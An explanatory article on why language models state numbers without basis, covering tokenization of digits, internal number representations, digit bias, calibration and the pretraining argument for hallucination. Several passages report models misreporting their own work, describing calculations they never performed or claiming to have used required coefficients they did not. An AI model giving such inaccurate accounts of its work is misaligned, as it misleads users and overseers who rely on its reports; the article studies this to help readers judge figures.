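# Why language models confabulate numbers, and how to judge the figures they give

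## What a confabulated number is and how a model arrives at a figure

Large language models are programs that write text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. That text contains many numbers, such as prices, dates, doses and test scores. Some come from a source or a calculation and others have no basis, but a model writes both in the same plain way. In numeric confabulation, a model states a specific figure as fact without an adequate basis in memory, a source or a calculation.

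Suppose an investor uploads a company's annual report, asks a model whether to buy the shares, and gets this reply (the company is fictional):

> Marrowby Foods came to the stock market at 240 pence a share. Revenue last year was £412 million, up 6.7 per cent. One supermarket chain buys 35 per cent of the company's output. The dividend will reach 14.2 pence next year.

The model arrived at each of the five figures in a different way.

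| Figure | What the model did | What would support the figure |
|---|---|---|
| 240 pence | Remembered it from text it was trained on | The prospectus, or a news story about the listing |
| £412 million | Copied it from the uploaded report | The line in the report, with its year and unit |
| 6.7 per cent | Calculated it from £412 million and the previous year's £386 million | Both revenues and the division |
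| 35 per cent | Estimated it from what is usual for food producers | The comparable companies, and a range |
| 14.2 pence | Forecast it | The assumptions, a range, and a record of past forecasts |

The investor sees only the left-hand column. The reply would look the same if the model had found the 6.7 per cent in the chairman's letter, or had skipped the division and written a plausible growth rate for a food company.

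Asking the model how it got a figure helps less than one would hope. The AI company Anthropic traced the internal workings of one of its smaller models, Claude 3.5 Haiku, for Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025). To add 36 and 59 the model ran two processes side by side, one approximating the size of the sum and the other fixing its last digit. When the researchers asked how it had reached 95, it described the schoolbook method of carrying the one. There the answer was at least right. Given the cosine of a large number to work out, the model sometimes claimed to have done a calculation of which the researchers found no trace. (Their method captures only a fraction of what the model computes, so this is strong evidence and not quite proof.)

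The problem persists in newer models. In *Execution-grounded evaluation reveals hidden failures in language-model calculations for environmental science*, Ran, Ma and colleagues (2026) required models to answer through code that was then run, so that an examiner could compare the claimed method with the executed one. They confirmed ten records in which the response described a computation that never happened. All ten came from smaller models, though the scan looked only at the wording of responses. In a milder case, the much stronger GPT-5.5 computed an answer to a problem about a drifting pollution plume with a different set of coefficients from the ones the question required, while its response stated that it had used the required set.

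Tone and references are weak guides to a figure's accuracy too. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) describes a working session in which Claude Fable 5, a 2026 model, produced accurate tables from result files but also invented three claims about the study's design, which it stated as confidently as the measured numbers. This was one session, and the inventions were not figures, but anyone who has used these systems for long will recognise the pattern. *Proof-Carrying Numbers (PCN)* (2025) warns that a fabricated value can appear beside a credible reference, so a citation does not show that the number is right.

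### How uncertainty disappears between the model and the page

Before a model processes text, software splits it into tokens, which are words, parts of words or, for numbers, pieces that often hold one to three digits. The model then computes a probability for every token that could come next. The program running the model picks one according to those probabilities, a step called sampling, adds it to the text and repeats the process. While computing the probabilities, the model produces internal activations, which are long lists of intermediate values. Researchers can record these and search them for information that never appears in the text.

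The probabilities come from training. In the first and largest stage, pretraining, the developer adjusts the model until it predicts the next token well across an enormous body of text. *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), from ChatGPT's maker OpenAI, points out that nobody labels the statements in that text as true or false. Later training tends to reward guessing over leaving an answer blank. The training data also contain little or nothing from after a date called the knowledge cutoff, so a model asked about last year's revenue may have no memory of it and depend entirely on the uploaded report.

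A number usually takes several tokens, hence several picks. Yan, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *Training Autoregressive Language Models on Rounded, Bounded, and Censored Numerical Labels*, write the probability of a whole numeral as the product of its digit probabilities, each given the digits before it. For a three-digit figure:

P(412) = P(4) × P(1 after 4) × P(2 after 41)

Suppose the model writes one digit per token, and the digits in 412 have probabilities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4. The whole figure has a probability of 0.9 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.216. If the program samples at those probabilities, nearly four runs in five will produce a different number. The investor sees only "£412 million", with no sign that any digit was uncertain.

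The model assigns a probability of 0.9 to a figure in the four hundreds and 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54 to one between 410 and 419. So it has decent support for "four hundred and something million" and poor support for the last digit, but the printed figure doesn't show this difference.

These probabilities measure how likely the text is to come next, not how likely the figure is to be true. A widely copied misprint could score 0.99. Some of the spread may come from different ways of writing roughly the same amount, such as "£412 million" and "£0.41 billion". Some comes from biases in digit choice, such as the excess of small digits that *Benford's Curse* (Shao, Lu and Yang, 2025) measured in several open models.

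*Eliciting Numerical Predictive Distributions of LLMs Without Autoregression* (2026) notes that the decimal point and the end of a number, which determine whether a figure is in the tens or the thousands, often come late in the writing. It therefore examines how much of the full number is already present in the model's activations before the first digit appears. If much of it is, someone with access to the activations, which a reader of the reply doesn't have, could learn how unsure the model was.

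Readers also infer certainty from how precise a number looks. People usually use round numbers for approximations and non-round numbers for precise values, a convention that *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025) traces through research on language. Speakers even choose round numbers to show that they do not know the exact value. Someone who reads "14.2 pence" will reasonably assume that somebody worked the dividend out to a tenth of a penny. But a model can generate the ".2" as one more token whether or not it has done that work.

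### What counts as confabulation

Neither "numerical hallucination" nor "confabulation" has an agreed definition. Shao and colleagues note this about "numerical hallucination", which covers miscounting, miscopying, swapping one number for another and making one up. "Confabulation" is more confusing, because researchers use it in nearly opposite senses.

*Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) reserves the word "confabulation" for claims that are wrong and arbitrary, meaning that the answer changes with irrelevant details such as the random seed used in sampling. For example, a model asked about the target of the drug sotorasib sometimes answers correctly and sometimes does not. Yarin Gal of Oxford co-wrote both that paper and *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (Kim, Gal and colleagues, 2026), which uses the word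 for an error that no rephrasing, instruction or sampling setting corrects. The later paper would call the sotorasib error a "semantic illusion", because the model gives the right answer on some attempts.

Most definitions require the statement to be false. NIST, the US government's standards agency, defines confabulation in its *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024) as confidently stated content that is erroneous or false. A few definitions depend instead on what the statement is based on. *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* says a model confabulates when it answers without sufficient knowledge to support the answer. *When Financial Fine-tuning Fails* (2026) counts any output value as confabulated if a checker cannot trace it to the input text. This suits a summary of a filing, but it would also include a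 share price that the model recalled correctly.

For someone who has been given a number, its basis is a more useful test than its truth. The investor asked because they didn't know the answer, so they can't tell whether 35 per cent is true, but they can ask what it is based on.

OpenAI gives the example of a model that does not know someone's birthday and guesses "September 10", with a 1-in-365 chance of being right. A definition that requires falsehood would count this as confabulation only when the guess is wrong, while the basis definition counts it every time. The basis definition seems correct here, because the model does the same thing each time and nobody has more reason to rely on the lucky answer. Its drawback is that researchers can rarely observe the basis for an answer. They mark answers right or wrong, so most published rates leave out lucky guesses and include errors with different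 causes.

Those other errors should have separate names because their remedies differ. If the model divides £412 million by £386 million and reports growth of 7.6 per cent, it has made an arithmetic slip, which anyone can catch by redoing the division. If it gives the same figure without doing the division, the figure is a confabulation.

A stale figure is one that used to be correct, as when a model gives the number of factories Marrowby had before the knowledge cutoff as the current number. Inventing a figure for a period after the cutoff is different, and Kim and colleagues list it among the causes of confabulation.

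A misattributed figure is real but belongs to something else, as when £412 million turns out to be the revenue of the year before last. *Beyond fabrication* (Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues, 2026) separates numbers in papers written by AI research agents into those that no experiment produced and those that came from the wrong experiment, metric or run. The distinction matters because a search for "412" in the annual report will find the number even though it is misattributed.

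Rounding is not an error. Yan and colleagues treat a measurement reported as 1.2 as standing for any value from 1.15 up to 1.25. On that reading, "about £400 million" is a true but less precise description of £412 million.

An honest estimate also claims less than a confabulation, and the difference lies in the wording. "Probably around a third, judging by similar producers" is an estimate that readers can weigh because it gives its basis. "A single supermarket chain buys 35 per cent" is a confabulation because it presents the same thin evidence as a fact about Marrowby. So is the claim that the dividend "will reach" 14.2 pence, unless the company has announced it. The evidence has to support the claim as worded, and what the model knew about food producers in general supported only a range.

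The hardest case may be a right number with the wrong unit. Suppose the report gives £412 million and the model writes $412 million. The digits come from the report, but a figure includes its unit, and the report doesn't support the claim about dollars. If the report printed the pound sign and the model changed it, this is a copying error, closely related to misattribution. If the report's table gave no unit and the model added "million" because revenues usually come in millions, the model copied the number and confabulated the unit. Either way, the investor has a wrong figure, possibly off by a factor of a thousand, and its digits will pass a quick comparison with the source.

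### Calibration, detectability and coverage

One response to confabulated numbers is to have the model state its confidence in each figure. Whether that helps depends on two properties that are easy to confuse.

Calibration is agreement between stated confidence and how often the answers are right. Of all the answers a calibrated model gives at 80 per cent, 80 per cent are correct. The usual measure, expected calibration error, sorts answers into bins by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy, weighting each bin by its share of the answers:

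ECE = Σ (answers in bin ÷ all answers) × |accuracy in bin − mean confidence in bin|

Suppose a model gives 100 figures, states 80 per cent confidence in each, and gets 80 right. All the answers fall in one bin, and the gap between stated confidence and accuracy is zero, so the calibration is perfect. But the confidence scores don't help an investor tell which 20 figures are wrong. *CALIBER* (2026) warns more generally that a model can look well calibrated by reporting its average accuracy for every answer.

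The investor needs detectability, meaning some signal that differs between right and wrong answers. Researchers measure it with AUROC, which *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) explains as a bet that a randomly drawn correct answer carries higher confidence than a randomly drawn incorrect one. AUROC is how often the bet wins. Perfect separation scores 1.0, while a coin flip scores 0.5, as does the model that always says 80 per cent.

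A model can also separate its right answers from its wrong ones perfectly and still be overconfident. If it says 99 per cent on its 80 right answers and 95 per cent on its 20 wrong ones, its AUROC is 1.0, but its average confidence is about 18 points too high. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) points out that raising every confidence by the same amount leaves AUROC unchanged, and for that reason prefers calibration as the guide for deployment. Yona, Geva and Matias (2026), in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, want evaluators to put discrimination, their word for detectability, first. A bank that processes ten thousand figures and budgets for errors can do a lot with calibration alone, but discrimination is more useful to someone who has an afternoon to check five figures and needs to know where to start.

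They also simulated how many correct answers a model must withhold when its confidence only weakly separates right answers from wrong ones. With good calibration, an error rate of 25 per cent and an AUROC of 0.71, a model that withholds its least confident answers until only 5 per cent of the rest are wrong also withholds 52 per cent of its correct ones. Published methods for factual questions mostly have an AUROC between 0.70 and 0.85, and even at 0.85 the model withholds about 28 per cent of its correct answers.

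Ranges raise the same issue. "Between 12 and 16 pence, with 90 per cent probability" is a prediction interval, and coverage is the share of such intervals that contain the true value. A set of 90 per cent intervals should have 90 per cent coverage, which nobody can judge from a single interval. Intervals with good coverage can still be useless. A model could get exactly 90 per cent coverage by answering "between zero and a million pence" nine times out of ten and giving a range that misses the true value the tenth time.

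Some of the information about a model's confidence that is lost when it writes an answer can be recovered. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024) compared people's confidence in models' answers with the models' own confidence. When the experimenters chose explanations whose wording reflected the model's confidence, people's trust matched actual accuracy more closely for all three models tested, and people became better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Their confidence was still generally less well calibrated than the models' own.

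## How models read, represent and write numbers

The £412 million in Marrowby's annual report reaches the model as tokens, and the developer decides before training how to cut digits into them. Some developers give every digit its own token. Others allow tokens of up to three digits, which makes 412 a single token but means that the tokenizer, the software that does the cutting, has to split anything longer. It can count off the threes from the left or from the right:

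| Cutting rule | 8302080 | + 3529456 | = 11831536 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threes from the left | 830 · 208 · 0 | 352 · 945 · 6 | 118 · 315 · 36 |
| Threes from the right | 8 · 302 · 080 | 3 · 529 · 456 | 11 · 831 · 536 |
| Single digits | 8 · 3 · 0 · 2 · 0 · 8 · 0 | 3 · 5 · 2 · 9 · 4 · 5 · 6 | 1 · 1 · 8 · 3 · 1 · 5 · 3 · 6 |

Splitting the numbers into tokens from the right lines up their place values. The last tokens, 080 and 456, both hold hundreds, tens and units, and add up to 536, the last token of the sum. The middle tokens add up to 831 and the first tokens to 11.

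Cutting from the left breaks this. The first tokens, 830 and 352, count ten-thousands and add up to 1182. But the sum has one more digit than the numbers being added, so its first token, 118, counts hundred-thousands. The leftover 2 moves to the start of the next token, 315, where a carry raises it to 3.

Reading is harder too, because the token 830 might be the number 830 or the start of 8.3 million, depending on how many digits follow. Dietz and Klakow (2025), in *IGC*, had this problem when they built a calculator into Llama 3.1, an open model from Meta. Three-digit tokens made it hard for the model to work out each digit's position, and the calculator worked properly only once the researchers lined numbers up by their first digit instead of their last.

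### Commas and the fourth digit

In *Tokenization counts*, Singh and Strouse (2024) measured how the direction in which numbers are cut into tokens affected the accuracy of OpenAI's 2023 models. They asked GPT-3.5 to add numbers of seven to nine digits, showing it eight worked examples before each problem. Its tokenizer cuts numbers from the left, but it has no tokens that mix digits with commas, so adding commas, as in 8,302,080, forces it to cut from the right. Commas raised GPT-3.5's accuracy from 75.6 to 97.8 per cent and GPT-4's from 84.4 to 98.9 per cent.

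The commas do not seem to have helped by making numbers look more like those in ordinary text, because putting "#" or "$" in the same places worked about as well. The extra computation that comes with added tokens does not seem to explain the benefit either, because neither extra spaces nor separators in the left-hand positions helped.

When the sum had as many digits as one of the numbers being added, GPT-3.5 did about equally well with either cut. When the sum was longer, as in the table above, it got only 8.25 per cent of the left-cut problems right. Nearly all of the wrong answers had the first three digits right and the fourth wrong, which is the digit that has to come from the leftover 2 and its carry. The number of carries in a problem made no visible difference, so the errors were not due to a general difficulty with long sums.

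This kind of error is easy to miss when checking a total. If the model writes 11,861,536 instead of 11,831,536, it is off by about a quarter of one per cent, so checking whether the figure looks roughly right won't catch the mistake.

GPT-3.5 could mostly fix the problem by rewriting the numbers with commas before adding them. When worked examples led it to do this, it did nearly as well as when it received the numbers with commas. Putting commas only in the answer helped less.

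### How current models cut digits

Developers still disagree about the best way to split numbers into tokens. *1,729 vs. १७२९* (Reddy, Schmidt and colleagues, 2026) shows that GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 split numbers into groups of three digits from the left, while Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro uses single digits. OpenAI's open models have a token for every number of one, two or three digits, according to *Value-Aware Numerical Representations for Transformer Language Models* (2026). *TokSuite* (2025) lists Qwen 3, Gemma 2 and Mistral's Tekken tokenizer as using single digits.

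According to *TokEval* (2026), nobody outside Anthropic knows definitively how Claude prepares text for tokenization. *Language-Specific Effects of Tokenizer Choice in Multilingual Language Models* (2026) uses a reverse-engineered version that splits numbers into groups of one to three digits, as GPT-4o's does. The *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026) cites Singh and Strouse's result as the reason for grouping digits from the right.

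Whether commas still help is harder to say. Reddy and colleagues gave four large models 336 arithmetic problems, with and without separators. Some of the models were at least as accurate with English-style commas as without them, which suggests that a milder form of the effect persisted in models from 2024 and 2025. Gemini 2.5 Pro was the exception and did badly whenever the numbers had separators. Reddy and colleagues suspect that its single-digit tokens contribute, but *Value-Aware Numerical Representations* cites controlled experiments in which single digits gave the best arithmetic. Comparing commercial models can't settle the role of these tokens, because the models differ in so many other ways.

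Other number formats caused more trouble than missing commas. The worst was the one common in continental Europe, where 922,436.38 is written 922.436,38. In Reddy and colleagues' statistical analysis, the odds of a right answer in that format were about a tenth of the odds in the English one. Part of the reason may be that groups of digits separated by full stops often appear in training text as internet addresses rather than in calculations. Telling the model which separators to expect hardly helped, but two worked examples raised accuracy by 20 to 60 per cent. It is probably best to convert figures from German accounts to the English format before asking a model to calculate with them.

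Numerals from other scripts, such as Devanagari or Thai, lowered accuracy by roughly 66 to 87 per cent on average when the rest of the question stayed in English. The models could usually translate the same numerals correctly when asked to do only that. A list matching each numeral to its Western equivalent helped the most.

### Why the size of a token matters

*When Tokenization is Secretly Output Supervision* (Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann, 2026) argues that how numbers are split into tokens mainly affects how models learn to write them, rather than how easily they read them. Training corrects the model one token at a time. For 347 + 231, a model with three-digit tokens must produce 578 in a single step. A random guess among the numbers would have a 1 in 1,000 chance of being right, and training would treat 579 as just as wrong as 112. A model with single-digit tokens would make three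 guesses, each with a 1 in 10 chance. Its chance of getting all three right is still 1 in 1,000, but training corrects each digit separately.

To test this, they trained very small models on three-digit addition and independently varied how the models read and wrote numbers. For example, a model might read 347 as a single token but write its answer one digit at a time. They also reversed the numbers, putting the units first, so that no digit of the answer depended on a later one. Models that wrote one digit at a time learned quickly and reliably, regardless of how they read the question.

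The final accuracies do not fit the argument neatly. In its best runs, the model that read single digits and wrote whole numbers got 98.9 per cent right, about the same as the 98.6 per cent for the model that read whole numbers and wrote single digits. Only the model that both read and wrote whole numbers lagged, at 85.3 per cent.

Baeumel and colleagues trained probes, which are simple classifiers or regressions, to read a quantity from a model's activations. Just before the answer began, the probes could read all three of its digits in models that write the whole number at once, but only the first digit in models that write one digit at a time, apparently because those models had not yet worked out the rest.

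When a model writes a total in normal order, the first digit may depend on a carry from the right, so the model has to look ahead. When Baeumel and colleagues repeated the experiment in this order, the probes read the second digit correctly 29 per cent of the time in one single-digit model and 69 per cent in another, compared with about 10 per cent for guessing. Such a model can therefore write the first digit when it has only partly worked out the others, and it cannot change that digit afterwards.

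*Modular Arithmetic* (2025) found a similar division in larger pretrained models. In models with single-digit tokens, it describes a main circuit for the next digit and a smaller one that may check for a carry. A model with three-digit tokens has to solve the whole sum at once.

Baeumel and colleagues surveyed 120 recent papers on numerical reasoning. Only 11 mention how the models split numbers into tokens, and 83 compare models that split them differently without saying so. Differences in arithmetic scores between models may therefore partly reflect differences between their tokenizers.

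### Numbers as positions on dials

The model turns each token into a vector, a list of up to several thousand values, which a stack of layers then modifies. *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (Kantamneni and Tegmark, 2025) studies these vectors for numbers below 100 in three open models: GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B.

They found that each number's vector combines a straight line with four circles. Position along the line grows with the number. Each circle works like a dial that returns to its starting point after a fixed count, called its period, and the four periods are 2, 5, 10 and 100. The dial with period 2 separates odd from even, and the one with period 10 gives the last digit. A line and a circle together make a spiral, hence the name helix. For a number a:

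helix(a) = C × [a, cos(2πa/2), sin(2πa/2), cos(2πa/5), sin(2πa/5), cos(2πa/10), sin(2πa/10), cos(2πa/100), sin(2πa/100)]

The matrix C turns those nine values into a full-length vector, and the researchers fit it separately for each model and layer.

A model can add numbers on such dials by adding their angles. For 36 + 59, the dial with period 10 has 36 at 216 degrees, or six-tenths of a turn, and 59 at 324 degrees, or nine-tenths. These add up to 540 degrees, or one and a half turns, which puts the pointer at 5. On the dial with period 100, the angles are 129.6 and 212.4 degrees, which add up to 342 degrees, the position of 95.

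The dial with period 100 would be enough if the model could read it exactly, but neighbouring numbers on it are only 3.6 degrees apart. On the dial with period 10 they are 36 degrees apart, so a little noise does less harm. Kantamneni and Tegmark suggest that models don't simply add along the line for a similar reason, just as people use decimal digits instead of slide rules.

They call the method the Clock algorithm and traced it through GPT-J's 28 layers:

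1. The model represents each of the two numbers as a helix at its own token.
2. Attention heads, the components that move information between tokens, copy both helices to the last token, mostly in layers 9 to 14.
3. Layers 14 to 18 combine them into a helix for the sum.
4. Layers 19 to 27 turn that helix into probabilities for the answer.

To test whether GPT-J uses the helix, Kantamneni and Tegmark gave it an addition problem with the wrong first number, then replaced its internal state with one rebuilt from the nine helix values for the right number. This moved the model towards the right answer almost as strongly as inserting its actual state for the right number did (7.21 against 8.34 on their scale). A state rebuilt from a standard statistical summary of the same size scored 6.13.

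The researchers did not find out exactly how the middle layers combine the two helices. They suspect trigonometric identities, such as cos(a + b) = cos(a)cos(b) − sin(a)sin(b), but could not isolate that step. The helix also explains integer division and multiplication by 1.5 less well, and the sum's helix mattered less in Llama 3.1 than in the other two models. Other researchers they cite think models add using a collection of rules of thumb rather than a single algorithm.

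### When the dials appear

Periodic patterns in a model's vectors do not prove that the model can use them. Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Convergent Evolution*, found peaks at periods 2, 5 and 10 in every language system they examined. The same peaks appear even in a count of how often each number occurs in the training text, presumably because people write so many round numbers.

A harder test is whether a probe can read a number's last digit from its vector. A transformer, the design behind most current language models, passed, as did some newer designs. An older type of network called an LSTM, trained on the same text, scored no better than chance, although its peaks were larger than the transformer's. When the researchers kept the numbers but moved them into unrelated sentences, the transformer's score fell from 85 to 29, on a scale where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect. Much of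 a model's representation of numbers therefore seems to come from the words around them.

Fu and colleagues also trained models from scratch on only addition, and whether the structure emerged depended on the tokenizer. Every run produced usable dials when numbers of up to nine digits were split into three-digit tokens. When each number fitted into one token, the result varied with the training method and the random starting point, and the probes stayed near chance.

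The reason is that tokens in a long addition wrap around at 1,000. Adding 700 and 500 in the last token leaves 200 there and carries a 1 to the token to its left, so the model has to learn remainders, which are what a dial represents. In the single-token problems, every total was below 1,000, so nothing wrapped.

Ordinary language models such as GPT-J and Llama 3.1 have usable dials for single-token numbers because they learned from general text. The tokenizer is therefore decisive only for models trained solely on arithmetic.

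### The method a model describes

Anthropic traced two processes in Claude 3.5 Haiku for the same sum, 36 + 59, and they divide the work in a similar way (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*). The part that handles the last digit resembles a memorised addition table. One entry, highlighted in a review of the paper, responds to numbers ending in 6 and 9 and favours answers ending in 5. It does the same job as the dial with period 10, though it is not clear whether Haiku stores numbers on dials.

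Haiku's explanation was that it carried the one, but neither mechanism does this. The most likely reason for the mismatch is that training text contains many explanations of carrying and very little about what happens inside a language model, so a model asked for its method produces the explanation people usually give. A described calculation is still useful for checking a figure, because the reader can redo it.

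### Comparing numbers in different notations

A model can also represent something correctly and then give the wrong answer. In *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say*, Yuchi, Du and Eisner (2026) asked models questions such as "Which is larger, 5.7 × 10² or 580?" When both numbers were in the same notation, the models always chose correctly. When the notations differed, seven open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters (values set during training) got only 50 to 70 per cent right, compared with 50 per cent for random guessing. GPT-4.1 got 94 per cent right.

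Probes on the activations of seven open models identified the larger of two numbers 93 to 99 per cent of the time. Other probes estimated each number's size. In Mistral-7B, their typical error was 2.3 per cent on artificial questions and 19 per cent on numbers in scientific papers.

Some models hardly compared the numbers. Each question followed one worked example whose right answer came second, and Llama-2-7B always chose the second number. When the researchers swapped the numbers in the example, it always chose the first.

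The gap between probes and answers arises partly because the probes learned from 8,000 labelled comparisons, while the models were given one example. When Yuchi and colleagues trained the models on the same comparisons, their average accuracy rose from 57 to 92 per cent, and adding the probe's objective to the training raised it to 95. So the models already contained the information but had mostly not been trained to use it for this question. A successful probe doesn't show that the model uses the same information when it answers, or that probes can flag wrong figures.

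When the two numbers differed by less than about 7 per cent, the small models were still near chance after five examples, and GPT-4.1 got 75 to 85 per cent right. It is therefore better to put figures such as £0.41 billion and £412 million in the same units before asking a model to compare them.

### A preference for small digits

When a model is unsure of a digit, the habits of its training text can tip the choice. In many collections of real-world numbers, small digits come first far more often than large ones. Benford's law gives the probability that a number starts with the digit d:

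P(d) = log₁₀(1 + 1/d)

Under Benford's law, 30.1 per cent of numbers begin with 1 and 4.6 per cent begin with 9. Shao and colleagues confirmed that the digits in a 22-terabyte collection of training text follow the law closely.

To test whether models learn to favour small digits, researchers assembled seven kinds of problem, including multiplication, simple equations and number sequences, with more than 1,000 examples of each. They balanced the answers so that every digit from 0 to 9 appeared equally often. An unbiased model would therefore write each digit about 10 per cent of the time. Mistral-7B often wrote the digit 1 more than 12 per cent of the time and wrote too few 8s and 9s. All six open models in the study favoured small digits.

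The skew was stronger when Shao and colleagues looked only at the first incorrect digit in each wrong answer. In Mistral-7B, these digits closely followed Benford's law instead of being spread evenly. The test works only for models that write numbers one digit at a time, because a model that writes 412 as one token does not generate the 4 separately.

They traced the preference largely to individual units, called neurons, in the last layers. To test whether these neurons cause errors, they switched off the 0.01 per cent that most favoured the digit 1, and only while the model was writing digits. Mistral-7B's share of 1s on one task fell from 21.6 to 10.7 per cent, close to the correct share.

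But accuracy barely changed across four models and four tasks, with results ranging from a loss of 1.4 percentage points to a gain of 1.3. On one task, the intervention corrected 5 per cent of Qwen2.5-7B's answers but lowered its accuracy by 0.8 points, so it must have made nearly 6 per cent wrong. Shao and colleagues treat the corrected answers as evidence that the bias causes errors. It probably causes some, but disturbing a model in almost any way will correct a few answers and make others wrong. They don't claim that the training text causes the bias, since proving that would require changing the text and training again.

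Digit bias therefore seems to contribute little to wrong numbers, but it could make them harder to spot. Forensic accountants look for invented figures by checking whether the digits depart from Benford's law. A model that falls back on the digit frequencies of real text may invent figures that pass this check.

### Larger models

Most of this detailed evidence comes from models far smaller than today's leading ones. The findings about how models store numbers probably carry over best to larger models. Fu and colleagues tested pretrained models from 124 million to 671 billion parameters, and probes could read remainders from all of them almost perfectly, even for numbers that span several tokens. The findings about how models add are less certain to carry over, since Kantamneni and Tegmark expect models of other sizes, or with other tokenizers, to use at least partly different methods.

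Errors tend to shrink as models get larger, though not steadily. The accuracy lost by splitting numbers into tokens from the left was smaller in GPT-4 than in GPT-3.5 and fell further in GPT-4's June 2023 version. It grew again in GPT-4 Turbo, which Singh and Strouse presume was a smaller model. There is no such comparison for digit bias, because Shao and colleagues studied only models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. Outsiders can't search a closed model such as GPT-4.1 for the neurons responsible for the bias.

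The biggest difference may be in how the models work. *Efficient numeracy in language models through single-token number embeddings* (2025) tested eight leading models on nine kinds of calculation and found that they depend heavily on long written reasoning. With written steps or code, a model does not have to produce a whole result at once. Copying out the numbers with commas helped GPT-3.5 in a similar way. The weaknesses of a single step therefore matter most when a model writes a figure straight into a sentence, as it may have done with Marrowby's 6.7 per cent growth.

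## Figures the model gives from memory

Marrowby's annual report doesn't include the price at which its shares were first listed, 240 pence. The model could only have taken that figure from its parameters, which store what it learned in training. If the training text had never mentioned the price, the model would probably have written one anyway. Researchers at OpenAI and Georgia Tech attribute this to pretraining, which teaches a model to produce plausible completions for facts it has never seen, and to the tests developers use to compare models, which reward it for giving them.

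### Facts that follow no pattern

Kalai and Vempala introduced the pretraining argument in 2024, in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*. It concerns what they call arbitrary facts, which can't be worked out from anything else in the training text. Birthdays are the standard example, because you can't work out one person's birthday from a thousand other people's. Researchers at OpenAI asked an open model, DeepSeek-V3, for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong.

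Kalai and Vempala estimate how often this should happen with a method that goes back to Alan Turing. They treat the birthdays in the training text as a random sample of all the birthdays people write about, and count those that appear exactly once. Two wordings of the same birthday count as the same fact, as *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (2026) explains. A sample with many one-offs has probably missed many other birthdays. Turing estimated that if one-offs make up 20 per cent of the sample, the next birthday drawn has a 20 per cent chance of being missing from it.

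A model can memorise a birthday that appears only once in its training text. It will also give dates for people whose birthdays never appear, because it imitates text that contains dates, and each of these guesses has a 1 in 365 chance of being right. The share of birthdays that appear only once indicates how many are missing from the text. If that share is 20 per cent, about 20 per cent of the model's birthday statements will be false. The model will rarely get a country's capital wrong, because every capital appears many times.

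### From writing answers to judging them

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, published in *Nature*, derive this result from a more general one. They compare writing a valid statement with an easier task, judging whether a given statement is valid. Any language model can do the easier task. It calls a statement valid if it assigns the statement a probability above a threshold, which is 1 divided by the number of possible errors. The test consists half of valid statements and half of errors picked at random. For any model:

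error rate when writing ≥ 2 × error rate when judging − (valid answers ÷ possible errors) − δ

Suppose a model never saw a person's birthday and can't answer "I don't know". Of the 365 possible dates, 364 are errors, so the threshold is 1/364. The model gives each date a probability of 1/365, just under the threshold, and so judges every date to be an error. It misjudges only the true date, but that date makes up half the test, so its error rate when judging is 0.5. With δ at zero, the formula gives 2 × 0.5 − 1/364 ≈ 0.997. A model that picks a date at random is wrong 364 times in 365, which is also about 0.997.

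The term δ measures a weaker kind of calibration than agreement between stated confidence and accuracy. It compares the total probability the model gives to statements above the threshold with how often those statements occur in the kind of text it trained on. Pretraining tends to make δ small. If the model gave these statements too much total probability, scaling all their probabilities down would improve its predictions, and pretraining keeps making such improvements until it finds no more. A model that answered "I don't know" to everything would make no errors, but it would predict its training text badly and have a large δ.

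For arbitrary facts, the bound becomes:

error rate ≥ s − 2/E − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here s is the share of training examples whose fact appears only once, E is the smallest number of possible wrong answers to any question, and N is the number of training examples. The bound holds with a probability of at least 99 per cent. With s = 0.2, E = 364, N = 100 million and δ = 0, it is about 0.2 − 0.005 − 0.015 = 0.18, so at least 18 per cent of the answers are false. With only 10,000 examples, the third term is about 0.9, so the bound is negative and gives no information about the error rate. Kalai and colleagues also show that a perfectly calibrated model can have an error rate of about s, so nobody can raise the bound by much.

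### A small company's revenue

Suppose the investor asks for Marrowby's revenue from five years ago without uploading anything. That figure appeared in one annual report and perhaps in a trade magazine, so the training text may contain it once or not at all. But the training text has many sentences that follow a company's revenue with an amount and very few that follow it with "I don't know", so a model that continues the pattern writes an amount.

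Revenue is less arbitrary than a birthday. A model that has learned that Marrowby is a food producer with sales of around £400 million can guess close to the true figure. But to the nearest million there are 201 possible revenues from £300 million to £500 million, so a close guess will usually still be wrong. The model's figures are therefore likely to be about the right size but to have last digits with no basis, which a reader is unlikely to notice. Kalai and colleagues expect still more errors when a fact can be written in several ways, as revenue can. Estimating the error rate would require counting how often each company's revenue appears in the training text.

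### How well the pretraining argument holds up

Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested the argument on very simple models that choose each item based only on the one before it. They trained these models on 10,000 film facts, each listing an actor, co-star, title, director, genre and year, and varied how often the facts repeated. As the share of facts that appeared only once rose from 0 to 100 per cent, the share of false statements rose from about 0 to about 50 per cent. This increase fits the theory, and the share of false statements could be lower than the share of one-off facts because the bound subtracts miscalibration, which also rose.

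They then made models overconfident on purpose by repeating some of the training examples, in some cases as few as 5 per cent. This cut false statements by up to 40 per cent, which supports the idea that a model can invent less by matching its training text less closely. (The journal gives the reviewers' initials and institutions, which match Kalai's and Vempala's, so this was not an entirely independent check.)

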